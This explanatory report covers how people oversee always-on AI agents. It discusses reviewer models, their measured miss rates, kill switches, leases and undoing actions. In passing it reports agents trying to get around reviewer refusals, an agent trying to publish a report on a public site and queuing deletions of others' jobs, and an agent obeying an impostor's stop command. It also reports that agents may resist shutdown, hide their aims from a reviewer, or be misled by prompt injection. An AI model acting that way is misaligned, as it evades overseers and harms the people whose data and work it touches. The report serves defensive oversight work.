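The agent's own recommendation can also make an approval less reliable. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly chose which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. The judgment calls often had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But if experts working on a problem agree with the agent that often, an owner glancing at her phone probably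 will too. The approval screen should show her the payee, the amount and any change in bank details before the agent's reasons for paying.

### Why people stop reading the questions

Even a well-designed question only helps if somebody reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Users are more selective when Claude asks them to approve a whole plan, which they reject 39% of the time.

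Anthropic tested how well people pay attention to permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

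The testers knew they were being evaluated, and they worked in a test environment where a bad command couldn't hurt their own projects. People may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also ran the study to support replacing manual approval with its own reviewer model, so it had an interest in the result. Still, the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline over a session, and Willison, who worries about what the reviewer model misses, agrees that "confirmation fatigue is real".

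Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

Away mode can recreate the same problem in the morning. If the harness holds every doubtful action overnight, the owner may wake up to 60 questions, and by the last ten she will be about as tired of them as the testers were. It's better to group related actions into a plan, such as "reply to these six customers and reject these two refunds", and to put payments and other irreversible actions at the top. Users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they think harder about them, although they may reject a plan because they want different work done rather than because it is dangerous.

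### From approving to interrupting

With experience, many people stop approving actions one at a time. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API. Its approval figures come from interactive Claude Code sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025.

New users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does before returning to the user. Anthropic interprets the two trends as experienced users switching from checking every step to intervening when they see a problem.

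The default settings may partly explain the change. In text reposted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have been switching to the setting they preferred. The most experienced users also averaged about five sessions a day to reach 750 between late September and February. People that keen on the tool may have trusted it more from the beginning.

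Interrupting an agent works only if someone is watching it. The users in the study were in interactive sessions, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough to sit through, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. If an agent completes 40 turns while its owner sleeps, nobody makes the three or four interruptions expected at the experienced users' rate. Some of those would only have added a detail or changed the plan, but others would have stopped a mistake.

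An owner's daytime settings are therefore a poor guide to what she should allow at night. Full automatic approval may be reasonable while she is watching the agent, because her ability to interrupt it partly replaces approving each action. If she leaves the same setting on when she goes to bed, the agent runs without either check.

### OpenAI's rules for dots

OpenAI puts its strictest limit on proactive research, in which a dot looks for useful updates without being asked. The dot can read connected sources that its owner has permitted and save private notes, but its research tools can't directly message other people, change content in connected apps, or control a browser or computer. Search Engine Journal reports that neither the dot nor its owner's settings can override these restrictions.

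For other work, the owner can set Custom Rules. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents* (2026), these set which actions the dot can take on its own, which need her approval and which it can't take at all. OpenAI also requires explicit consent for some actions, such as permanent deletion, and leaves some sensitive steps to the user. Tom's Guide gives changing a password as an example. Before a dot takes an action that could affect an account or share information, a reviewer model checks the action against the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements.

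The read-only limit is a good rule for when the owner is away because it doesn't depend on anyone answering, and an owner who is tired of questions can't switch it off. But it applies only to proactive research. While working on an assignment, a dot can operate its own browser and cloud computer.

A dot that came across the $400 invoice during proactive research could only make a note for the morning. If the owner had assigned it to handle her bills, it could open the supplier's website, request the extra day if her rules allowed that, and prepare the payment for her approval. Her Custom Rules should therefore require approval for anything she wouldn't want it to do while she's away.

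She should also check which apps the dot can use. Dots share their plugin permissions with ChatGPT and Codex, according to Search Engine Journal, so an accounting app she connected to ask ChatGPT a question may also be available to her dot overnight. On Enterprise plans, administrators can separately turn off a dot's cloud browser, network access and use of a cloud computer.

### Letting administrators decide in advance

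In a company, administrators can settle many of these questions before an agent runs. Glean, which sells AI search and agents to businesses, lets employees schedule agents that run from start to finish without anyone confirming each run. According to Glean's *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, administrators choose which write tools (tools that change something) can run without the user's confirmation. All other write tools either need confirmation or can't run in the background.

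The default is therefore safe even if an administrator forgets about a tool. A company can also require moderators to review each agent before publishing it and to limit who may schedule it. A running agent can read only what the person who scheduled it is allowed to read, no matter who built the agent.

Glean recommends starting with read-only runs and adding write tools later, if at all. It advises companies to keep bulk deletion and permission changes out of background runs, and to cap the number of items one run can change. An agent's destinations should also be fixed. It might post to one named Slack channel, but it should never write to "all email addresses in the thread", because a stranger who joins would receive whatever it sends.

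Some changes to an agent's configuration automatically switch off its existing schedules, and each user has to turn them on again. A person therefore has to decide again whether the changed agent should run on a schedule, much as Shajari's system withdraws permissions when old test results no longer apply. But an overnight job can also stop unexpectedly, so users need a notice when their schedule is off.

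Glean differs from dots mainly in who can loosen the rules. A dot's owner can give it more freedom at the end of a frustrating day, while an employee using Glean needs an administrator to let a new write tool run unattended. This makes hasty decisions less likely, but the administrator has to judge the tool without knowing which payment or message will come up at 2:10 a.m. Moderators have the same limitation because they review before publication. Glean has no separate screen for its approval process, so companies rely on moderators' control over publishing.

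Glean therefore advises companies to keep background work simple and predictable, and to save complex planning and ambiguous requests for when a person is present. This advice suits a nightly sales report, for which an administrator can list the sources, tool and destination, but it rules out an open-ended job like "look after my bills".

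## Can a second AI model approve actions instead?

When a job is too open-ended for anyone to approve its steps in advance, a separate AI model, called a reviewer model, can approve or refuse each action the agent proposes, at any hour. OpenAI and Anthropic both added one to their coding agents in spring 2026, so most of the published evidence is about code.

### How Auto-review works

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for developers, it works like this:

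1. Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit approved folders and run local commands. These actions don't go to the reviewer.
2. When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as open a blocked website or edit a file in another folder, it requests approval.
3. The harness sends the request to the reviewer, which is itself a Codex agent with a narrower job. The reviewer also gets a compact record of the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and its tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning.
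4. The reviewer approves or refuses the action and gives a reason. It considers what the user asked for, the security policy and the likely harm.
5. If the reviewer refuses, Codex receives the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. It must find a much safer way to continue, or stop and ask the user.
6. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, the harness ends the turn.

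Step 6 is a circuit breaker, needed because an agent may try to get around a refusal. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra sometimes tried to get around other barriers. But the harness counts refusals within a single turn, so the next trigger would restart an always-on agent's count unless the developer saved it between turns.

The user can approve an action after the reviewer refuses it. Her approval covers only that exact action and allows one retry, which the reviewer still checks. The reviewer takes her approval into account but can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

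In the illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox and refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

At these rates, an agent taking 2,000 actions a day would ask its owner 144 questions a day under manual approval, but only about four a week with Auto-review.

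### What OpenAI's tests count

OpenAI's April results come from several tests that measure different things.

| Test | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests | Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| Overeager actions | Invented cases of unintended data transfer, weakened security or irreversible operations that it refused | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection | Invented attacks from three selected categories that it refused | 99.3% |
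| MonitoringBench, hard set | Records of an agent's work in which it would have refused at least one action | 96.1% |

The first result measures convenience more than safety. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with a sample of requests that users had approved in March. Since people approve nearly everything, their approval isn't strong evidence that an action was safe. The 0.9% of these requests that the reviewer refused could include both false alarms and dangerous actions that the users had missed.

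The 90.3% figure is the reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous cases it caught, so the reviewer missed about one in ten. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a reviewer that made the agent useless by refusing every request would still score 100%.

The prompt injection result covers attempts to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included all their attack categories, such as destructive deletion and data tampering, the score fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. Still, the 90.2% figure matters more to an owner whose agent can delete files.

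These results also come from an older reviewer, which used GPT-5.4 Thinking with little reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at detecting risk and working out what the user wanted, so a current reviewer may well miss less.

### How many harmful actions would get through?

The number of harmful actions that get through depends on how many the agent requests and on the reviewer's recall. OpenAI's snapshot doesn't include the number of harmful requests, so the calculation has to assume a figure.

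Suppose 5 of the 720 requests were harmful. If the reviewer misses 9.7% of those 5, it lets through 5 × 0.097, or about 0.49 harmful actions per 10,000 actions. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day reaches 10,000 in five days, so one harmful action would get through about every ten days.

The table applies the same assumption to other ways of handling the requests. Over ten days, the agent makes 1,440 requests, 10 of them harmful. The second row uses the 13.6% catch rate of the human testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts.

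| Who decides | Harmful actions that go ahead in ten days | Questions for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 0 |
| An owner as inattentive as the testers | 8 or 9 | 1,440 |
| An owner who never makes a mistake | 0 | 1,440 |
| Auto-review | 1 | About 6 |

The comparison is rough because it combines results from different tests.

The snapshot also limits how far off the assumption can be. If the reviewer catches 90.3% of harmful requests and refused seven of the 720, at most about eight were harmful. With eight, one harmful request would get through roughly every six days. If all seven refusals were false alarms, there may have been almost no harmful requests.

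That limit doesn't hold if the reviewer does worse on real work than on invented cases. If it catches only half of the harmful requests, seven correct refusals would mean it had approved another seven, or more than one a day for this agent. An owner could have someone check a random sample of approved actions, since the refusals alone don't show what the reviewer missed.

### Claude Code's auto mode

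Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code on March 24 and made it available to all users in July, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), scheduled tasks in Anthropic's cloud, which run while the user is away, now also start in auto mode where it is available. By default, these tasks can use every service the user has connected.

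Codex sends actions to its reviewer when they need to cross the sandbox boundary, whereas auto mode decides what to review by the type of action. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Hughes explains that the agent can read files, and edit those inside the project folder, without review. Shell commands, web requests, changes elsewhere on the computer and new subagents go to the reviewer.

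The review has up to two stages. In the first, the model answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, a second stage looks at the same material again with more careful reasoning. Anthropic published results for both stages when it launched the feature:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
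| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. That trade-off makes sense when a developer is waiting for the agent to finish, but an absent owner might prefer to use only the stricter first stage. If her agent sends 144 actions a day for review, the first stage would block about 12 harmless ones, which she could sort out in the morning.

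The 17% miss rate is valuable because it comes from real mistakes by the agent, but the sample is only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't given it permission to overwrite the change's history.

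Judging whether the user has consented to an action is probably harder with an always-on agent. A coding session begins with a request from the user, but a run at the bicycle shop may begin with a customer's email, weeks after the owner's last relevant instruction. If she said only "look after complaints", a strict reviewer will refuse almost everything and a lenient one may approve a refund. A standing permission with a specific scope gives the reviewer a clearer rule to apply.

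### What the reviewer gets to read

Anthropic gives its reviewer less information than OpenAI does. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision. Without the results, the reviewer also doesn't see web pages and emails, where an attacker's instructions are most likely to appear. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions.

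The drawback is that the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel appointment 417, the reviewer can't verify whether that number came from the calendar or the agent made it up. OpenAI's reviewer can check the calendar result, but it may also read a malicious email that has already misled the agent.

Anthropic partly compensates with a separate check on incoming text, which warns the agent when a web page or file looks like an attack. The reviewer also checks tasks when the agent hands them to a subagent. Without this check, the subagent's reviewer would treat the agent's instruction as the user's, and anything in it would seem authorised.

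After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. If Claude Code is running with no way to ask, it ends the process instead. That is a safe way to fail, but it can leave an overnight job half done.

### More recent results for auto mode

Anthropic published newer results in August. It ran auto mode on the same 1,053 dangerous commands it had shown to the human testers, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%. It also had Apollo Research attack auto mode with invented cases. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%.

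Anthropic looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The lower rate is encouraging, but users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The figures also don't cover harmful sessions that the safety systems missed.

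Anthropic also commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to compare auto mode with OpenAI's product. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with no reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to block, and the result doesn't show that Anthropic's reviewer is better.

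The same test provides better evidence about Auto-review. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of the attacks on Sol succeeded, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is a large improvement, though well below the 99.3% in OpenAI's own test of selected attacks. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, so the current version may do better.

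Auto mode did much worse in another test. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios that varied in how much damage an action could do and how risky the setting was. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond the agent's authority (115 of 142). It also blocked about 20% of the acceptable actions.

This is partly because auto mode doesn't send some of these types of action to its reviewer, but the reviewer still missed 70% of the ones it received. The study used an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and ambiguous requests are probably rarer in ordinary work than in the study. Still, owners often give vague instructions, and this result suggests that a reviewer tested on clearly dangerous commands may be much less reliable when instructions are unclear.

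Tests that count only successful attacks can also miss a reviewer that allows too much. *Ajar* (2026), a tool for testing agents' defences, starts with a harmless task and generates tool calls that the task doesn't need. In a banking example, the agent needs to read a file of notices from a landlord. A good reviewer should refuse both a payment to an attacker and a request to open an unrelated file about a change of address. *Ajar* tested five defences, including auto mode, and found that neither the attack success rate nor the share of useful tasks completed could show how much unnecessary access a defence allowed.

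### The check on dots

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before dots act. As with Codex, a second model examines proposed actions. For dots, it compares them with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* reports that the safeguards can also pause or stop a dot's work if they detect malicious instructions or behaviour. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* explains that the usual safety checks cover anything a dot does with what it learns during proactive research.

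TechRadar gives no figures for how often the check misses a harmful action or blocks a good one. Auto-review's figures are a poor substitute, because they come from a coding agent whose requests mostly involve commands, files and network connections. A dot also sends messages and makes bookings, and whether these cause harm often depends on facts about the people involved. A reviewer can more easily recognise a command that uploads a password than a polite email that offends the shop's best customer.

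Grok Bot, an agent from xAI, has a similar check called Auto Review. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, most actions go ahead without a question, but some produce an approval card, and the agent waits for the user's answer. An action that matches a user's "ask first" rule always produces a card. Users' rules can only make the agent's behaviour stricter. This suits an absent owner because Auto Review can't approve a payment that she has said must wait for her.

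### The case for delegating approval

A reviewer model doesn't get tired. Anthropic found that auto mode's block rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, while the human testers' attention faded. Using a reviewer model also gives users less reason to turn off their protections. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox, which allowed the agent to do almost anything because Python is a programming language. Auto mode ignores broad rules like this while it is on, so the commands still go to the reviewer.

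Reviewers also make long unattended runs practical. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight and have code ready for engineers to review in the morning.

At Anthropic, the reviewer has prevented some serious mistakes that an absent owner could not have stopped in time. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this, and Claude asked the user what to do next. In another long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and queued deletions that would have ended other people's training jobs.

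Whether having a second model approve actions makes an agent safer depends on what it replaces. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission checks, but arguably a step back for those who carefully reviewed every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An absent owner can't do that, so she must usually choose between letting a second model review the action and making the agent wait until morning.

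### The case against

Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped. OpenAI was working to fix those cases, but doesn't expect that this kind of system will ever provide firm guarantees. Unlike a spending cap in ordinary code, which blocks every paid call once the limit is reached, a reviewer might approve an action it refused earlier.

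The reviewer and the agent may also share blind spots, since companies often build both from similar models. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but the second check would add nothing if both missed exactly the same actions. A reviewer from a different company might help, but it could still have learned similar habits from similar text.

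Even people and models seem to miss some of the same things. In Anthropic's study, auto mode let through 116 of the dangerous commands. The human testers had caught 6 of those (about 5%), compared with nearly 15% of the ones auto mode blocked. Asking a tired person to check everything the reviewer approves would therefore add very little protection.

Auto-review also doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of all actions in OpenAI's snapshot. If the bicycle shop's owner lets an agent edit her invoice folder, it can overwrite every invoice without sending a request to the reviewer. Programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their files, but a shop owner may not have kept any.

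A model that deliberately hid its aims would be a harder problem. It could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues say Auto-review isn't meant to protect against this. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a July incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now monitors its most advanced models in most settings, including all internal uses that involve tools.

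### Which actions should a reviewer decide?

A reviewer is most useful for actions that are too varied for fixed rules but where a wrong decision wouldn't be disastrous. In the bicycle shop, it could decide whether a draft appointment reply fits the owner's instructions, or whether the agent may open an unfamiliar supplier's website. Permanent deletion and password changes should stay forbidden even if the reviewer would approve them. xAI similarly says its Auto Review should complement narrow access and explicit approval rules, not replace them.

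Owners can also get better results from the reviewer by reducing the number of requests it handles. If an agent keeps asking to do the same safe thing, OpenAI recommends changing the sandbox to allow it, with a rule as narrow as possible, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve large numbers of requests.

A good recall figure can easily mislead an owner about payments. Without a reviewer, paying the $400 invoice at 2:10 a.m. cost less on average than risking the $30 late fee only if the chance of fraud was below about 7%. A reviewer that caught 90.3% of fake invoices would raise that threshold to about 44%, and the owner might conclude that she could safely let the agent pay.

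But OpenAI measured that 90.3% on overeager actions by a coding agent, not on fake invoices. If the invoice looks real and the owner has asked the agent to pay her bills, the reviewer has little reason to refuse the payment. Her rule for paying after notice already requires comparing the bank details with earlier payments, which would protect her better.

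## How do you stop an agent from a distance and undo what it did?

If a reviewer model misses one harmful action in ten, the owner has to deal with that one, perhaps from her phone on a train. She first needs a kill switch, a control outside the agent that ends its activity whether or not the agent cooperates. Then she needs a way to repair the damage.

### Why typing "stop" isn't enough

When the owner types "stop" into a chat, the harness adds the word to the model's input for its next turn. If the agent has just started a script that deletes emails one by one, the script can finish before the model reads the message. The model may then misread it, perhaps by leaving one folder alone and moving on to the next.

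An agent can also obey too readily. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop command should therefore do nothing except stop the agent, and it should come through a channel that checks the sender's identity.

The off switch must work without the model's cooperation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that researchers have warned that an agent may resist attempts to shut it down. Even a model that is willing to stop can lose track of an instruction, get stuck in a loop or follow instructions in a stranger's email. If the harness crashes, programs that the agent started may keep running with no model in charge of them.

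### What each control leaves running

Stronger controls act on the software and accounts around the model. The table lists them in the order an owner might apply them.

| Control | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The harness refuses further tool calls | New actions | A payment already sent, or a program already running |
| The process ends | The current run | A timer that starts another run, or software that restarts the agent automatically |
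| The owner disables triggers and holds queued events | New runs | Subagents, and jobs that other services have accepted |
| The harness ends the subagents | Delegated work | Anything else that holds a working credential |
| The owner revokes credentials at each service | New requests to that service | Instructions the service already has, such as a scheduled email |

Refusing tool calls is the gentlest control because it leaves the agent's records intact, but popular frameworks for building agents don't do it reliably. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six of them, including LangGraph and OpenAI's Agents SDK, and found that in all six an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

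Khan found a similar fault in approval pauses. Suppose an agent requests a refund, which needs approval, and at the same time asks to send the customer a message about it. Five of the frameworks can pause before an action, and all five would hold the refund but send the message, so the customer could hear about a refund that the owner then rejects. In tests with four models, on three tasks that tend to trigger this fault, an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. No action did when Khan sent every action through a gate outside the framework, and the gate took about a millisecond each time.

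The fault is probably rarer in everyday use. Khan tested older models, such as GPT-4o, and on a standard customer-service benchmark they mostly made changes one at a time. The gate controls only the actions that pass through it, so a program with its own network connection could bypass it.

Ending the process stops the loop, but not the agent's schedule. The OpenClaw agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could schedule jobs such as "check calendar in 20 minutes", so if the owner kills an agent at 2:10, it might be running again at 2:30. The owner has to disable its triggers too. Holding queued events is better than deleting them, because some are customers' emails. But somebody should look through them before restarting the agent, because its first job could otherwise be the one that caused the trouble.

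Work can continue even after these steps if the agent has passed it to another service, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains. For example, an agent might reserve wheels with a supplier and leave a message in an ordering service's queue to complete the purchase. The owner's software then gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's original access token and detects that the process has ended. But the ordering service still has the message, so it buys the wheels. MCP and A2A, two common protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other, treat cancellation only as a request, so a confirmation doesn't prove that the work has ended.

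You may have to stop each subagent separately. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a simpler system, where revoking an agent's credential automatically invalidates those of all its subagents, and no subagent's credential can outlast its parent's. If two people share a subagent, Zhu and Wang would withdraw only the authority that came from the stopped agent, so that the other person's work can continue.

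The last layer is revoking the agent's credentials. The owner has to do this at the service that issued them, because deleting the agent's copy of a key leaves the key valid. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested automatic revocation by planting decoy credentials for attacking agents to find. The system cut off three agents the first time each used a decoy, then denied their 58 later requests. Other agents kept their access because each agent had its own identity.

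Revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel instructions that a service has already accepted. If the agent told the mail service to forward all incoming email to another address, the forwarding continues after the agent loses its access. The owner of the bicycle shop would also have to look for scheduled emails and recurring payments.

Zhu and Wang tested this gap in a small simulation. An action the agent had already scheduled still went through both after a cancellation and after the system centrally withdrew the agent's authority. Only a barrier at the receiving service blocked it, and that barrier still held after a restart. Their system reports an agent's authority as ended, partly remaining or unknown, and never treats a lack of response as proof that the agent has stopped. A stop button should do the same, because an owner who sees "stopped" will no longer check on the agent.

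She can test her stop switch before she needs it. She could schedule a harmless job that writes a line to a file every minute, press stop, and check a few minutes later whether the job wrote any more lines after that.

### How much damage a delay allows

Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second, and its owner needs 150 seconds to notice, find her phone and stop it. By then, the agent has deleted 5 × 150 = 750 emails. With a cap of 50 deletions an hour, the harness blocks further deletions after ten seconds and limits the loss to 50 emails in that hour, however long she takes to respond.

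If a faster switch halved her response time to 75 seconds, she would still lose 375 emails. She would have to stop the agent within ten seconds to do as well as the cap.

The difference is much larger when she is asleep. Over eight hours, the agent could delete 144,000 emails without a cap, enough to empty most inboxes, or 400 with one. If the harness also halts the agent the first time it reaches the cap and waits for her to restart it, she loses only 50.

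The cap has to count emails rather than tool calls, because one call can delete a whole folder. It should also cover any 60-minute period, not each hour on the clock. Otherwise the agent could delete 50 emails just before 3:00 and another 50 just after.

### Leases and dead man's switches

A kill command works only if the agent receives it. If the agent's computer loses its connection to the owner's phone, the owner can't stop the agent, although the agent may still be able to reach her other accounts. A lease avoids this problem because the agent's permission expires unless something renews it.

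*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) describes leases for agents on supercomputers. Each machine regularly sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, that reports its condition. If all is well, a coordinator grants the machine a lease, which expires at:

time the heartbeat was sent + length of the lease − safety margin

With a 60-second lease and a five-second margin, a machine that sent its heartbeat at 3:00:00 must stop at 3:00:55 unless it gets a new lease. It counts the 55 seconds from when it sent the heartbeat, not from when the lease arrived, so it always stops before the lease expires on the coordinator's clock. The coordinator can then give the work to another machine without risking that both will do it.

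Leases also prevent a restart from reviving old permissions. In *HearthNet* (2026), a system of agents for smart homes, if an agent crashes and comes back with an expired lease, the coordinating agent rejects its command and makes it request a new authorisation based on the current state of the home.

A shorter lease limits damage but stops healthy agents more often. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (2026), a proposed standard for monitoring agents, marks an agent as unreachable after 2.5 heartbeat intervals of silence, which tolerates one lost message. If a lease followed the same rule with a heartbeat every 20 seconds, it would lapse after 50 seconds, in which time an agent deleting five emails a second could delete 250. With a heartbeat every two seconds, the lease would lapse after five seconds and the loss would fall to 25 emails, but a network fault lasting slightly longer than that would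 stop a healthy agent.

Heartbeats show only that software is running. An agent stuck in a loop could send them on time all night, so renewal should depend on the owner or on something that can detect trouble, such as a program that counts deletions.

A lease that only the owner can renew is a dead man's switch: it stops the agent if she doesn't check in. The shop's owner sometimes doesn't read her 8:00 summary until noon, so the gap between check-ins can reach 28 hours. A 24-hour limit would stop the agent on those late mornings. A 30-hour limit would not, but an agent that went wrong just after she checked in could continue for 30 hours. The switch therefore helps if she falls ill, loses her phone or forgets about the agent, but it offers almost no protection against fast damage.

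It should warn her a few hours before it fires, then limit the agent to reading and drafting instead of shutting it down. *Law at the Speed of AI* similarly proposes narrowing an agent's authority where a complete stop would cause serious loss.

### When the provider stops the agent

The company that supplies the model can also halt an agent. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), automated classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the task continues. If the agent runs on a developer's own software through OpenAI's API, the task stops, so that software needs to save the task's progress and tell the owner.

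The provider can monitor an agent while the owner sleeps, but that monitoring isn't designed around her particular wishes. An agent with permission to tidy an inbox might delete 750 emails without doing anything that looks unauthorised.

For riskier work on its own models, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of identifying a concern, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show by then that a serious warning is false, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*. Thirty minutes may be reasonable when staff have to investigate a complicated warning, but it may be too slow for an agent deleting five emails a second, which would remove 9,000 in that time.

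OpenAI warns that its checks on Astra may sometimes stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks, but it gives no error rate. If the checks wrongly stopped one run in 1,000, an agent that wakes every 15 minutes would lose a run about every ten days.

Automatic revocation can make similar mistakes. In *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a decoy it had found instead, and the system cut it off. A false alarm like this does little harm if the agent was sorting newsletters, but it can cause damage if the agent was halfway through changing something.

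### The danger of halting halfway

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents recover from interruptions. Each task ran twice on simulated business services, once normally and once with a fault at a chosen moment. The faults were technical, but deliberately stopping an agent with a kill switch can leave the same half-finished work behind.

The table covers four multi-step tasks, such as updating a database, and combines results for two models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Each figure is the share of runs that recovered, counting only those where the agent could do the task without a fault.

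| What the agent did after the fault | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Change made, but confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried again | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Tried again with a code that marks repeats | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Consulted its own log, then tried again | 76.7% | 0% | 45.6% |
| Checked the service before trying again | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

Interrupting an agent before it makes a change is fairly harmless because the agent can start again. When the interruption came halfway through a change, the only approach that ever worked was for the agent to check what it had already done before continuing, and all the successes came from one of the four tasks. In that task, the agent could look up what it had already set up and continue from there. In another, the interruption left some files locked, and checking did not unlock them.

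The best protection against duplicate payments after a lost confirmation is a service that detects and ignores repeated requests. Across the benchmark's 12 test tasks, recovery from lost confirmations was 33.2% when only some services could do this and 97.2% when all of them could. This works only if the request carries the same code each time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored from a saved state may write a slightly different request, which the service then treats as new. The harness should therefore save the original request and resend it rather than let the model write another.

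These results suggest that a kill switch needs two settings. One lets the agent finish its current step before stopping, which suits an agent that has cancelled a customer's old appointment and is about to book the new one. The other stops the agent immediately, which is better when it is deleting an inbox. After an immediate stop, the harness should mark every action without a confirmed result as unknown until it has checked with the service whether the action went through.

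### How much can be undone?

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes. The examples here come from the bicycle shop.

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading the price list | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Editing the price list | 31 |
| Compensable | Another action at a known, limited cost | Cancelling an order for a small fee | 18 |
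| Hard to recover | A person's help or an unpredictable amount of work | Regaining an account after a password change | 39 |
| Irreversible | Recovery isn't possible | Sending the customer list to a stranger | 115 |

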